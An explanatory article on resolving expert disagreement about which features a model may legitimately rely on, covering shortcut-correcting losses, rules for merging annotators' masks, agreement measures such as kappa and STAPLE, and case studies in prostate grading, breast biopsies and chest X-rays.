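# Resolving disagreement among experts about which reasons a model may legitimately use

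## Correcting a model's reasons, and why expert disagreement matters

A machine-learning model turns an input, such as a photograph, a blood test or a loan application, into an answer. People mostly judge such a model by how often its answers are right, but they can also judge its reasons, meaning the features, image regions, findings or considerations that shift the output when they change. An expert's judgment on these reasons is reason-level feedback. For example, a dermatologist corrects a reason by telling the developers that the model should ignore the coloured plaster next to a mole, whereas telling them that the mole is harmless corrects only the answer.

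Methods for using this second kind of feedback have existed for years, but most assume a single correct set of reasons. Experts often disagree, sometimes about whether a feature bears on the outcome at all, and sometimes about whether a decision may fairly or lawfully rest on it. Somebody then has to combine their conflicting marks into one training signal, and different ways of combining them produce different models.

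### A plant-disease model that relied on the background

Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020), in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, trained neural networks to tell healthy sugar beet leaves from leaves infected with the fungus that causes Cercospora leaf spot. The images were hyperspectral, with each pixel recording many wavelengths of light instead of three colours. The network's accuracy, averaged over the two classes, was 99%, which was suspiciously high because only about half of the infected samples had visible spots. The team then made heat maps of the image regions that most affected the output, and these highlighted the agar, the gel the leaf pieces lay on.

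The agar was a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data for reasons unrelated to the task. An expert marked the background as irrelevant, and the team retrained the network with that correction. Accuracy on the original kind of image fell from 99% to 95%. The team also tested both networks without the shortcut, replacing the background of the test images with average values from the training images. The corrected network scored 82%, while the uncorrected one scored 50%, no better than chance. The correction was less successful on ordinary colour photographs, where some decisions still depended on the background.

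Schramowski and colleagues call the procedure explanatory interactive learning. The system picks a case and shows the expert its answer and an explanation, usually a heat map. The expert corrects whichever is wrong, the developers update the model, and the loop repeats until the model is good enough or the expert's time runs out. If the answer is wrong, the expert supplies the right label, and the procedure treats the explanation as wrong too. The procedure is meant for cases where the answer is right but the explanation is wrong, which ordinary labelling cannot fix because the label needs no correction.

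In *Perspectives on Incorporating Expert Feedback into Model Updates*, Chen, Bhatt and colleagues (2022) sort the ways an expert's feedback can correct a model into changes to the training data, the loss function (the quantity that training minimises) and the set of models that training may choose from. Changing the data can be very simple. In a test on pictures of clothing with misleading pixels added, Schramowski and colleagues made copies of each training image, scrambled the pixels in the copies that the expert had rejected and kept the label. One copy per image raised test accuracy from 48% to 82%, and three raised it to 85%. Changing the loss function also raised it to 85%.

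### The "right for the right reasons" loss

That loss function comes from Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*. For every training case and every feature, an expert fills in a mask M: 1 if the feature is irrelevant, 0 if it is not. The gradient g measures how much the model's output would move if that feature changed very slightly. Training then minimises

loss = error on the answers + λ · Σ (M · g)² + a general penalty on large weights

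where the sum runs over all cases and features. Where M is 0 the middle term vanishes and the model may use the feature freely. Where M is 1, any sensitivity to the feature raises the loss, and λ sets how steeply. Ross and colleagues advise choosing λ so that the first two terms have similar size.

They penalised irrelevant features instead of rewarding relevant ones because even a relevant feature should have a small gradient when the case is clear-cut, and nobody knows in advance how large the gradient ought to be. They chose a penalty over deleting the features because a mask may be imprecise even when a human drew it.

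The main demonstration used handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. The square's shade encoded the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. Without correction, the network scored 99.6% in training and 55% on the test, compared with 96% on test digits without squares. Penalising the network for relying on the squares solved the problem.

A smaller experiment of theirs is more relevant to disagreement. They built tiny images that two rules could sort equally well, one about the colours of the corners and one about three pixels in the top row. With no guidance, the network learned the corner rule every time. When the team marked the corners as irrelevant, it learned the other rule. Two experts who disagreed about which pixels were irrelevant would have obtained two different models from the same data, both accurate, and comparing their accuracy could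 not have shown which expert was right.

Current methods build on the 2017 loss and have surpassed it. One weakness of the 2017 loss is that the gradient it uses can change drastically after an imperceptible change to the input. Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, therefore penalise the largest gradient in a neighbourhood of each training case. They tested this on photographs of skin lesions, where coloured patches appear in about half of the benign images. Accuracy on the group of images classified least accurately was 63% with the original loss and 78% with the best version of theirs.

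Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, raise the more basic doubt that a penalty of this family may change the heat map more than it changes the model. They pasted items of clothing onto photographic backgrounds and added a shortcut: a coloured patch, a matching background or a tint over the whole picture. Penalties on the explanation moved up to 14 percentage points more of the heat map onto the clothing, on average, but raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points. Using the expert's mask to blank out everything except the clothing, and training on those images as well, raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points. Blanking works only where the shortcut can be cut away, and it helped much less against the tint. The images were artificial, but the warning applies to any expert who checks a correction by looking at the new heat map.

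Other recent work uses concepts instead of pixels. In *Beyond Explanation*, Thapa, Quest and colleagues (2026) route a medical-imaging model's predictions through a layer of named concepts, so that a developer can change one concept and see how the diagnosis changes. They check with domain experts which concepts matter and which merely coincide with the disease, then generate altered examples for further training. On ultrasound images from the Mayo Clinic and on chest X-rays, the model's accuracy held steady and sometimes improved.

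A better score after a correction is not proof that the expert was right, either. Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022), in *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, compared six correction methods and fed them faulty masks as well as good ones. On the digits with squares, one method gained 18.2 points from correct masks and 17.8 from arbitrary ones. Another gained 20.2 from correct masks and lost 22.1 with arbitrary ones. They also found that penalising a wrong reason does not ensure a right one. After they had trained a skin-lesion model to ignore the coloured patches, its heat maps lit up the dark corners of the photographs, a shortcut nobody had marked. (Different explanation methods often contradicted each other about the same image, which makes the expert's job harder still.)

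### Three experts and one feature

Suppose three experts look at one feature, and two of them call it irrelevant. The loss takes a single value for the mask M. A majority vote gives M = 1, so the penalty is g², as if all three had agreed. Averaging the marks gives M = 2/3, and because the loss squares the mask, the penalty falls to 4/9 of g². A third option is to compute the loss separately for each expert and average the results. Two experts contribute g² and one contributes nothing, so the penalty is 2/3 of g². The averaged mask is a practical option, since Ghitu and colleagues allow any value between 0 and 1.

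| Experts who call the feature irrelevant | Majority mask | Averaged mask | Average of the three losses | One objection is enough | All must object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 0 | 1/9 | 1/3 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 of 3 | 1 | 4/9 | 2/3 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 of 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

*Weight on g² in the penalty, under five rules for combining the experts.*

A toy calculation shows the effect on the model. Let w be the model's weight on the disputed feature, and suppose the model's error on the answers is (w − 1)², so w = 1 fits them best. The gradient is then w, so training minimises (w − 1)² + λc·w², where c is the number from the table. The minimum is at w = 1/(1 + λc). With λ = 9, the weight is 0.10 under the majority mask, 0.14 under the averaged losses, 0.20 under the averaged mask and 1 under a rule that requires unanimity.

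A developer could raise λ to make up for a small c. But this also raises the penalty on every feature that all three experts reject by the same factor, so the disputed feature's penalty weight is still 4/9 of theirs under one rule and 2/3 under the other. The averages also satisfy none of the experts, since the two who wanted the feature gone find it still in use and the third, who wanted it left alone, finds it suppressed.

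Researchers who work on hate speech face the same choice with real annotators. These annotators highlight the relevant words, rather than the irrelevant ones, and every other word counts as irrelevant. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) uses a majority rule, under which a word counts as relevant if at least 50% of the annotators who highlighted anything in that post chose it. If only two annotators highlighted anything, the "majority" mask keeps every word that either of them marked.

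Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, compared the two extremes on a collection of such posts. One version kept every word that any annotator had highlighted, and the other kept only the words that all of them had. Across four language models, keeping every highlighted word mostly helped more. However, training with highlights improved the average score on only six to eight of fourteen tasks, depending on the model. Ghitu and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they deliberately damaged their masks of irrelevant pixels. Enlarging a mask did the most harm, because it also suppressed features that the model needed, while shrinking it had very little effect. Both results favour leaving a disputed feature available to the model, at least when the experts disagree about whether it predicts anything.

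The way disagreement about reasons is resolved can also change the model's answer. *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a post about immigration that two annotators labelled hate speech and one labelled merely offensive. A model trained on majority labels and majority highlights classified it as hate speech. A second model, trained on graded versions of both, classified it as offensive with a probability of 0.7. Because the second model also learned from soft labels, which record the share of annotators who chose each label, the highlights alone may not explain the difference.

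Every rule for combining experts' judgments is "value-laden", as Chen and colleagues put it, because it may favour one expert over another or break ties to someone's disadvantage. Majority voting has the further defect that the majority's views on the separate reasons can contradict the majority's verdict, a problem familiar from courts with several judges.

### Valid reasons and permissible reasons

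An expert may set M to 1 because the feature is not a valid reason, meaning that it has no causal or otherwise stable link to the outcome and predicts it only through an accident of the data, as with the agar. The expert may also do so because the feature is not a permissible reason, meaning that law, policy or ethics forbids basing the decision on it, however well it predicts. For example, if a model for screening job applications has learned to use pronouns, an employer's lawyer will want it to ignore them even if past hiring makes them an excellent predictor of who got the job.

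The mask records the same 1 whether an expert objects to a feature's validity or its permissibility, but disputes about the two have to be resolved differently. If two experts disagree about validity, they can collect data in which the suspected accidental correlation no longer holds, as Schramowski and colleagues did by overwriting the background, and see whether the model still works. If they disagree about permissibility, an accuracy test is irrelevant. Other evidence, such as who would bear the errors, still matters but does not answer the question alone. The advice to leave disputed features available also fails here because it rests on predictive performance, and a feature that one lawyer considers illegal does not become acceptable because it improves predictions.

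The two questions are easily confused because the same tools serve both. *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning for Bias Mitigation in Visual Gender Classification* (2026) applies the loop of explanation and correction to bias. Chen and colleagues imagine a lawyer reviewing a model that predicts reoffending. The lawyer says that a certain factor "usually has limited importance", which is a claim about validity, and the developers respond with a penalty on the gradient. They could have used the same penalty if the lawyer had called the factor discriminatory, but it would have been a weaker remedy, because a model that loses one variable may rely more on others that carry the same information. Ghitu and colleagues acknowledge this risk for shortcuts in general. When the lost variable is a protected characteristic such as race or sex, the replacement is a proxy, a variable that predicts solely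 or largely because it stands in for that characteristic.

Friedrich and colleagues define a confounder as an image region that correlates with the class but "is not a causal factor" in determining it. Taken literally, this definition would count most diagnostic signs as confounders, because they are usually effects of the disease. Leaf spots do not cause the fungal infection, and a fever does not cause influenza. Doctors rely on diagnostic signs because the disease produces them in much the same way in every clinic. The useful test of validity is whether the link between a feature and the disease would hold in a new place, with new equipment and different staff. A feature can pass this test whether it causes the disease, results from it, or shares a cause with it.

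Whether a reason is valid can depend on what the model is for. Ross and colleagues describe a model meant to prioritize pneumonia patients, which learned that asthma lowered the risk of returning to hospital. Asthma patients in the records did return less often, because they had received better care. The pattern might have predicted returns well as long as care stayed the same, but using it to decide who needed care was dangerous because it would have removed the treatment that lowered the risk. Experts who disagreed about whether asthma was a valid reason might simply have had different uses in mind.

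### Measuring how far experts agree

Agreement on answers is a poor guide to agreement on reasons. In *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (2025), annotators judged whether one sentence follows from another and then explained their choice. They based their decisions on different things, and individual annotators had recognisable habits of reasoning. *Fine-Grained Perspectives* (2026) also finds different explanations behind identical labels, although it used few annotators and no significance tests. So developers who want to know whether their experts agree about reasons have to measure it directly.

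The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of cases in which two raters give the same judgment. Its weakness is that people agree by chance, and they do so very often when one of the possible judgments is much more common than the other. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If p is the observed agreement and e is the agreement that chance alone would produce, given how often each rater says yes, then

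kappa = (p − e) / (1 − e)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance, and negative values mean less than chance.

Suppose that two experts each judge whether a feature is present in 100 cases, and that they agree on 92.

| | Both say present | Only the first does | Only the second does | Both say absent | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common feature | 46 | 4 | 4 | 46 | 92% | 0.84 |
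| Rare feature | 2 | 4 | 4 | 90 | 92% | 0.29 |

Each expert says the common feature is "present" half the time. Chance agreement is therefore 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, and kappa is 0.42/0.50 = 0.84. Each expert says the rare feature is "present" in only 6% of cases, which raises chance agreement to 0.06² + 0.94² = 0.887. Agreement can then exceed chance by at most 0.113, and kappa falls to 0.033/0.113, or about 0.29.

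The low kappa for the rare feature reflects real disagreement, although some statisticians regard this sensitivity to rare features as a flaw in the measure. Both experts saw the rare feature in only two of the ten cases where at least one did, compared with 46 of 54 for the common feature. These proportions, 0.20 and 0.85, are a measure called intersection over union, which ignores the cases that both experts left blank. Ignoring them matters for masks, which are mostly blank. In the hate-speech posts that Kamp and colleagues used, the highlights covered about a fifth of the text, so two annotators could agree on most words while highlighting quite different ones.

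Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two raters. Fleiss' kappa works for larger groups. It averages the agreement over all pairs of raters and calculates chance agreement from how often the group as a whole uses each category. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It can be used when some judgments are missing, and on an ordered scale it can count ratings that are close together as a smaller disagreement than ratings that are far apart.

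For numerical scores, such as the percentage of an image that looks diseased, researchers usually report the intraclass correlation, or ICC. This is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between cases, rather than from differences between raters or random error. Readers need to know which version of the ICC a study used. Some versions measure the reliability of a single rater, and others measure that of a panel's average score, which is normally higher. Versions also differ in whether they count it as disagreement when one rater always scores two points higher than another. The ICC also rises when the cases vary more, even if the raters are no more careful.

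Muscato and colleagues report alpha for both the labels and the highlighted words in two collections of posts. In the English collection, which had three annotators per post, alpha was 0.42 for the labels and 0.49 for the highlighted words. In the Portuguese collection, where two experts made a simpler choice between offensive and not offensive, it was 0.75 for the labels and 0.62 for the words. So people can agree either more or less about reasons than about labels. We can't tell from alpha why annotators disagreed, because an annotator who misread a post lowers it in the same way as one who read the post correctly but has a different view of what counts as hateful.

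## Pathology: explaining the grade of a prostate cancer

Pathologists grade prostate cancer by the shape of the glands under a microscope. The less a tumour resembles normal glands, the more aggressive it tends to be. The Gleason system, which Donald Gleason developed in 1974, gives each area of tumour a pattern number. The patterns originally ran from 1 to 5, but pathologists later merged 1 and 2 into 3. In small research samples, the Gleason score is the most widespread pattern plus the highest one, so it runs from 6 (3 + 3) to 10 (5 + 5).

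Each pattern has its own recognised signs. Separate glands point to pattern 3. Poorly formed glands and cribriform glands, which have several holes like a sieve, point to pattern 4. Tumour cells that grow in cords, in solid groups or singly point to pattern 5. Two pathologists can therefore agree on the pattern and disagree about the reason for it, but most datasets record only the pattern or the score. In *Pathologist-like explainable AI for interpretable Gleason grading in prostate cancer*, Mittmann, Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues (2025) also collected the reasons and trained a model, GleasonXAI, to identify them.

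### Collecting the reasons

The team first built a vocabulary by working with an experienced prostate pathologist to split a standard description of Gleason grading into separate findings. A panel of nine specialists then updated the wording to current terminology. The list has three levels: the three patterns, nine "explanations" such as poorly formed glands, and about thirty sub-explanations such as slit-like openings in the glands.

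Fifty-four pathologists from ten countries, with a median of 15 years' experience, took part. They worked on 1,015 tissue cores, small discs that laboratories mount side by side on a slide. Each core came with its graded areas already outlined, and three pathologists independently marked the findings that explained the grade.

The team's processing removed some disagreement before anyone measured it. Pathologists who rejected all the listed findings could write their own, but the team converted these to the nearest entry on the list. Where one pathologist's marks overlapped, the team kept only the later mark or the one with the higher pattern in the training data, so if a pathologist gave two reasons for the same glands, only one would have remained.

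### Merging the grades with STAPLE

Between one and six pathologists outlined the graded areas in each core. Where there were several, the team merged their outlines with STAPLE. Warfield, Zou and Wells (2004), in *Simultaneous truth and performance level estimation (STAPLE)*, designed the method for medical images, where hand-drawn outlines are often the only acceptable standard even though people draw them differently.

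STAPLE assumes that there is one true outline, which nobody can observe, and that each rater's drawing is an imperfect copy of it. The algorithm estimates the true outline together with two numbers for each rater. Sensitivity is the share of pixels inside the true outline that the rater marked, and specificity is the share of pixels outside it that the rater left unmarked. *Quantification of LV function and mass by cardiovascular magnetic resonance*, which applies STAPLE to outlines of the heart, describes two alternating steps. The algorithm uses its current estimates of the raters to calculate how likely each pixel is to lie inside the outline, then uses those probabilities to update its estimates of the raters. It stops when the numbers settle. For each pixel,

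P(inside) = π·A / (π·A + (1 − π)·B)

where π is the probability before anyone's marks are taken into account. A is a product with one factor per rater: the sensitivity of a rater who marked the pixel, or 1 minus the sensitivity of one who did not. B is the matching product for a pixel outside the outline: 1 minus the specificity of a rater who marked it, or the specificity of one who did not.

Suppose two raters with sensitivity 0.6 and specificity 0.7 mark a pixel, and a third with 0.95 for both leaves it blank. Then A = 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.018 and B = 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.086. If π is 0.5, the probability is 0.17, so STAPLE leaves the pixel out even though two of the three raters marked it.

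STAPLE can thus overrule a majority, but it estimates each rater's reliability from the same drawings. A pathologist who correctly sees something the others miss will look unreliable, and raters who share a mistake will make one another look reliable. *Blinded, bias‐controlled multi‐rater evaluation of human‐versus‐AI brain metastasis segmentation* has a similar problem. It scores three physicians and an AI model against a STAPLE outline made from the physicians' own drawings, which gives the physicians an advantage over the model.

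Merging can also produce an outline that no expert would have drawn. In 19 of the prostate cores, STAPLE's result matched no meaningful biological structure, often because the areas were tiny or fragmented. An observer replaced each of these results with the individual pathologist's drawing that came closest.

Assuming one true answer is harder to defend for reasons than for outlines, because the same glands can be both fused and irregular in contour. Mittmann and colleagues considered it infeasible to merge the explanations into a single label per pixel, whether by majority vote or STAPLE, and kept all three pathologists' marks.

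### Agreement falls as the reasons become finer

The three pathologists agreed much less about detailed findings than about patterns. The 2024 preprint by Mittmann, Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues, which has the same title as the published paper, gives Fleiss' kappa for every label. These values measure agreement on whether a label was used anywhere in a core.

| Level of detail | At least two of three agree on a pixel | All three agree on a pixel | Kappa, lowest to highest label |
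|---|---|---|---|
| Gleason patterns | 97.5% | 61.3% | 0.68 to 0.79 |
| Explanations | 86.4% | 45.4% | 0.15 to 0.71 |
| Sub-explanations | 67.8% | 30.0% | −0.01 to 0.58 |

*Agreement among the three pathologists who annotated each core. The pixel figures cover all tissue, including benign areas.*

Among the explanations, kappa averaged over the groups of three was 0.61 for individual glands and 0.50 for poorly formed glands. Agreement was poor on single cells and compressed glands. The published text gives 0.145 for single cells and 0.180 for compressed glands, but these figures are swapped in the preprint's table, which fits the results for the separate groups better.

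The averages hide large differences between groups. For comedonecrosis, an area of dead cells in the middle of a tumour gland, kappa ranged from −0.05 in one group to 0.85 in another. Comedonecrosis was rare and the groups saw different cores, so some of this spread is chance. Even so, a developer who hired only one group could have concluded that comedonecrosis is a reliable label or that it is worthless, depending on the group.

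At the finest level, 20 of the 29 sub-explanations that anyone used had a kappa below 0.2. The list itself caused some of this disagreement. Its first version gave very closely packed glands, with little tissue between them, as a sign of pattern 3, and almost the same description as a sign of pattern 4. The two descriptions had kappas of 0.02 and 0.03. A pathologist who left a sub-explanation unmarked may have seen the feature but chosen a similar description for it. This lowers kappa just as it would if the pathologist thought the feature was absent.

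### The effect of showing the grade in advance

The pathologists who supplied the reasons knew the grade before they started. The team encouraged them to choose findings from another pattern if they disagreed with the grade, and some did, mostly at the borders between 3 and 4 and between 4 and 5. But the agreement on patterns, with kappas of about 0.7 to 0.8, largely measures how often three pathologists departed from a grade they had all been given, not how often they would have reached it independently.

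The displayed grade also inflates agreement on the reasons, because it narrows the choice. To see how large the effect could be in an extreme case, suppose that half of the cores are labeled "pattern 4" and that the pathologists ignore the tissue. Each pathologist independently chooses "poorly formed glands" at random for 80% of the pattern 4 cores and never for the others. Two pathologists will then agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the pattern 4 cores and on all of the others, or 84% overall. Each chooses this reason for 40% of all cores, so chance agreement is 0.4² + 0.6² = 52%. Kappa is then 0.32/0.48, or 0.67. The actual kappa for poorly formed glands, pooled over all cores, was 0.53.

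The real pathologists did look at the cores, but nobody knows how far their kappas would fall if they annotated them without seeing the grade. The grade probably raised agreement on patterns the most, so it may also account for part of the drop in agreement from patterns to explanations. Comparisons between reasons for the same pattern are safer, because a pathologist who knows that an area is pattern 5 must still judge whether the cells form cords or lie singly. The pooled kappas were 0.53 for cords and 0.18 for single cells.

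### What merging the categories gained and lost

Because the sub-explanations were unreliable, Mittmann and colleagues trained GleasonXAI on the nine broader explanations. Merging sub-explanations raises agreement when pathologists have used different words for the same thing. For example, the list had two entries for glomeruloid glands, which resemble the filtering units of the kidney. One described the general resemblance, and the other described a tuft of cells attached to the gland at a single point. Their kappas were 0.15 and 0.17 separately, but kappa rose to 0.33 when either entry counted as "glomeruloid glands".

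However, higher agreement does not make the broad category better evidence. Merging categories can only increase pixel-level agreement, and using a single category would produce 100% agreement. Whether a finding is a valid reason for a high grade depends on how patients with that finding fare, which the team did not test. The output of a model trained on broad categories also does not show which finer feature it detected, so nobody can use it to check whether one feature predicts the course of the disease better than another. The finer detail is still available, because the pathologists annotated at the finest level and the team published their annotations.

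### Soft labels and the soft Dice loss

GleasonXAI gives every pixel a probability for each explanation, then adds up the probabilities of the explanations for each pattern. This makes it a form of concept bottleneck model, like the medical-imaging model that Thapa and colleagues built on named concepts. A pathologist can reject the explanation "poorly formed glands" and see which pattern depended on it. But the bottleneck does not show how the network recognised the glands, and the network could have relied on a shortcut such as the colour of the stain.

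If two pathologists label a pixel "poorly formed glands" and one labels it "cribriform glands", a majority vote records 1 for poorly formed and 0 for cribriform, while a soft label records 2/3 and 1/3. When all three chose different explanations, there was no majority, so the team had to leave those pixels, 13.6% of the tissue, out of its majority-vote training. It kept them when training on soft labels. With only three raters, however, the shares are rough estimates. If pathologists in general were evenly split between two labels, three of them would still be unanimous a quarter of the time.

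Keeping the shares in the data does not ensure that the model learns them, because this depends on the loss. Cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification, is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the shares, here 2/3 and 1/3. GleasonXAI used a different loss, based on the Dice score, which measures how well two areas overlap: twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas. For probabilities p and soft labels y,

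soft Dice loss = 1 − the average over classes of 2·Σ(p·y) / Σ(p + y)

where the sums run over pixels. Averaging over classes gives a rare explanation as much influence as a common one, which is useful when benign tissue fills most of the image.

Wang, Popordanoska and colleagues (2023) point out in *Dice Semimetric Losses* that the soft Dice loss can be lower when a model's prediction is more certain than the pathologists were. For the label "poorly formed glands" alone, the example pixel has y = 2/3. If the model predicts the matching probability, p = 2/3, the loss is 1/3. If it predicts p = 1, the loss falls to 0.2.

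In *Noisy Image Segmentation With Soft-Dice*, Nordström, Maki and colleagues (2023) prove the general result for two classes, a structure and its background. Apart from exact ties, the best prediction for every pixel is 0 or 1, and the cut-off is half the best Dice score that any outline could achieve. This is because a small rise in the prediction p at one pixel changes the score by about (2y − D)/S, where D is the current score and S is the sum in the denominator, and this change is positive whenever y is above D/2.

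If the best achievable score is 0.8, the cut-off is 0.4, and the loss acts like a majority vote among three raters. The cut-off drops if experts rarely agree. If only one of three raters ever marks a finding in any given place, the best score is 0.5 and the cut-off is 0.25, so a single mark makes the ideal prediction 1. The training objective would then have changed, without anyone choosing this, from majority rule to accepting any one expert's mark.

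GleasonXAI has ten competing classes, so the two-class proof does not directly apply, and the trained model behaved differently. For the explanations that pathologists marked least often, including comedonecrosis, only one pathologist had marked about nine in ten of the marked pixels. The model gave these explanations some probability but ranked them second or lower. Overall, its probabilities were somewhat closer to the share of pathologists who marked each explanation than were those of a model trained with cross-entropy on the same soft labels.

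Wang and colleagues offer a corrected loss that is lowest when p equals y. They tested it, combined with cross-entropy, on seven sets of medical outlines by three to seven raters. Training on averaged outlines instead of majority votes raised the Dice score against the majority outline only from 76.8% to 77.3%. A score that also took account of minority marks rose more, from 73.0% to 77.0%. On the brain tumour task where raters disagreed most, averaging lowered the first score from 58.6% to 52.4% and raised the second from 38.7% to 55.1%. Anyone judging the two methods on that task would have had to decide first whether the majority was the right standard. (When Mittmann and colleagues tried a loss from this work, their training became unstable.)

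### Whether naming the reasons cost accuracy

Mittmann and colleagues report that GleasonXAI reached a Dice score of 0.713 on the Gleason patterns, compared with 0.691 for a model trained directly on the patterns. Both models used the soft Dice loss. DKFZ, the German Cancer Research Center, says in its press release *transparent artificial intelligence improves assessment of prostate cancer aggressiveness* that explainable AI is possible "without compromising performance". The full results in Mittmann and colleagues' preprint are less favourable.

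| Trained on | Labels | Loss | Dice score on patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns | Soft | Soft Dice | 0.691 |
| Patterns | Majority | Cross-entropy | 0.725 |
| Patterns | Soft | Cross-entropy | 0.736 |
| Explanations | Soft | Soft Dice (GleasonXAI) | 0.713 |
| Explanations | Majority | Dice | 0.643 |
| Explanations | Soft | Cross-entropy | 0.632 |
| Explanations | Majority | Cross-entropy | 0.369 |
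| Sub-explanations | Soft | Soft Dice | 0.438 |
| Sub-explanations | Soft | Soft Dice at all three levels | 0.685 |

*Overlap with the pathologists' majority view of the pattern, averaged over three training runs.*

With the loss held fixed, training on explanations did no harm and may have helped a little. The best model trained on patterns scored 0.736, about 0.02 higher than GleasonXAI, but a hospital may reasonably accept the lower score to get an output that pathologists can check. The last row is also encouraging, because a model that learned all three levels at once recovered most of the accuracy lost by training on fine findings alone, although its predictions of the findings themselves were worse.

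The scores measure agreement with pathologists who had seen the grade, and only on pixels where at least two of them agreed, so they provide little evidence about whether the named reasons are right. On the explanations, GleasonXAI's Dice score was 0.643, or 0.367 when every class counted equally. The model never ranked some explanations first, including comedonecrosis, which pathologists must look for when assessing a patient's risk. A screen that shows only the most likely explanation would therefore never show comedonecrosis, even though the soft labels had preserved it during training. Mittmann and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch between training on soft labels and displaying hard ones.

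### Breast biopsies without a shared starting point

*Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens* (Elmore, Longton and colleagues, 2015) examined how pathologists perform when nobody gives them an answer first. In the study, 115 pathologists from eight US states each read 60 slides without being given standard definitions. The researchers compared the 6,900 readings with a reference standard set by three experts, who had judged the cases separately and then discussed the ones they disagreed on.

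The pathologists matched the reference in 75.3% of readings. The rate was 96% for invasive cancer, 87% for benign tissue without atypia, 84% for ductal carcinoma in situ (cancer cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts), and only 48% for atypia (abnormal growth that falls short of cancer). Pathologists chose a milder diagnosis in 35% of atypia readings and a more serious one in 17%.

Kappa, calculated from the published counts, is 0.66 for the four diagnoses together and 0.45 for atypia against everything else. The second figure is close to the prostate study's 0.43 for cribriform glands, but the comparison is loose because the breast study compared individual pathologists with a panel's verdict, used a single slide per case, and deliberately included many cases of atypia and carcinoma in situ.

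The experts on the panel disagreed too. Before their discussions, they were unanimous on 75% of the cases. In the cases they later agreed to call atypia, their separate readings had matched that verdict only 80% of the time. Elmore and colleagues say there is no evidence that the panel's classifications predict patients' outcomes better than those of the other pathologists. A reading that differed from the panel's was therefore not necessarily a mistake.

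Some of the disagreement may come from pathologists being inconsistent with themselves. *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies* cites earlier work in which pathologists read the same breast biopsies again six months later. They repeated their own diagnosis for 92% of invasive cancers and 84% of carcinomas in situ, but for only 53% of cases of atypia. Much of the disagreement about atypia could therefore be random variation, which adding more raters would average out. If pathologists instead consistently use different thresholds, adding raters would only measure more precisely how many favour each one, and someone would still have to choose. A soft label of 2/3 could arise either way, but having some of the pathologists annotate the same tissue twice would help distinguish the two explanations.

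## Radiology: what counts as evidence in a chest X-ray

The pathologists who graded prostate cancer chose their reasons from a fixed list. For *CheXthought*, Sharma, Long and colleagues (2026) instead asked radiologists to explain chest X-rays aloud while using the cursor to trace the areas they were describing. 501 people in 71 countries made 103,592 recordings about 50,312 images. Each image had between 2 and 36 readers, but the average was about two. Fewer than half of the readers were qualified radiologists, and the rest were still in training.

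Radiologists disagree about which parts of a chest X-ray, and which facts about the patient, support a finding. Researchers have a separate disagreement about what to do with signals that radiologists would reject or cannot see, such as traces of a patient's race.

### Agreement on findings, regions and reasoning

The readers agreed most about findings with a distinctive appearance. Fleiss' kappa was 0.92 for pneumothorax (air around the lung, which makes it collapse), 0.90 for pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) and 0.89 for an enlarged heart. It was only 0.30 for pneumonia and 0.23 for "pleural other", a label covering several abnormalities of the lung's lining. Sharma and colleagues attribute the low agreement more to vague definitions than to rarity, because fractures were also rare but had a kappa of 0.70. With "pleural other", readers tended to name the scarring or thickening they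 saw instead of using the broader label.

These readings were not fully independent. The original hospital report became available in a side panel after about two minutes, and readers spent a median of 5.3 minutes on each recording. Some of their agreement may come from having seen the same report, much as the prostate pathologists had all seen the same grade. The pneumothorax figures are also hard to reconcile. A kappa of 0.92 means two readers can differ on at most 4% of images, yet the paper gives a disagreement rate of 37.6% on a test set of 300 images. Either those images were far harder or disagreement was counted differently there.

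For the traced regions, the mean intersection over union was 0.60. This measures where two people looked during the whole reading, not which region they based a particular finding on. Some overlap is inevitable because everyone searches the same lungs. Sharma and colleagues divided the chest into 16 zones, and one typical group of readers visited 10 of them on average. Two people who each picked 10 zones at random would overlap by about 0.45. The comparison is rough because the published figure uses finer maps, but 0.60 is less impressive than it appears.

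The spoken explanations had a mean similarity of 0.35, measured with a language model that compares the meaning of words in context. This number is not on the same scale as kappa, so it cannot show that radiologists agree less about reasons than about findings. Two readers who gave the same reasons in a different order or at a different level of detail would also have scored lower.

Qualified radiologists agreed about findings more than the most junior trainees did (kappa 0.79 against 0.68). But the regions they traced overlapped slightly less than the trainees' (0.60 against 0.63), and their explanations were the least alike of any group's. These last two differences are small, but neither suggests that experienced radiologists converge on one way of reading an X-ray.

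Prakash, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested agreement about location more directly in *CheXTemporal*. They showed doctors two X-rays of the same patient, taken at different times, and named one finding. The doctors drew boxes around it in both images and recorded whether it had changed, without seeing the hospital reports. A second radiologist repeated some of the cases without seeing the first answers. Across 497 cases, the boxes had a mean overlap of 0.43. About 70% of the matched boxes reached 0.3, but only 39% reached 0.5.

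An overlap of 0.43 can mean that both doctors marked the same abnormality. If one of two equal-sized boxes sits a fifth of its width to the side and a fifth of its height lower, the boxes share 64% of their area, but their intersection over union is only 0.64/1.36, or 0.47. The instructions also allowed coarse boxes. Agreement was best for enlarged hearts, at about 0.70, because the heart has a clear outline. For pneumothorax in the later image, the overlap was about 0.31, although Sharma and colleagues' readers had agreed almost perfectly on whether a pneumothorax was present. The two studies used different readers and images, but they suggest that experts can agree on a finding while drawing its location quite differently.

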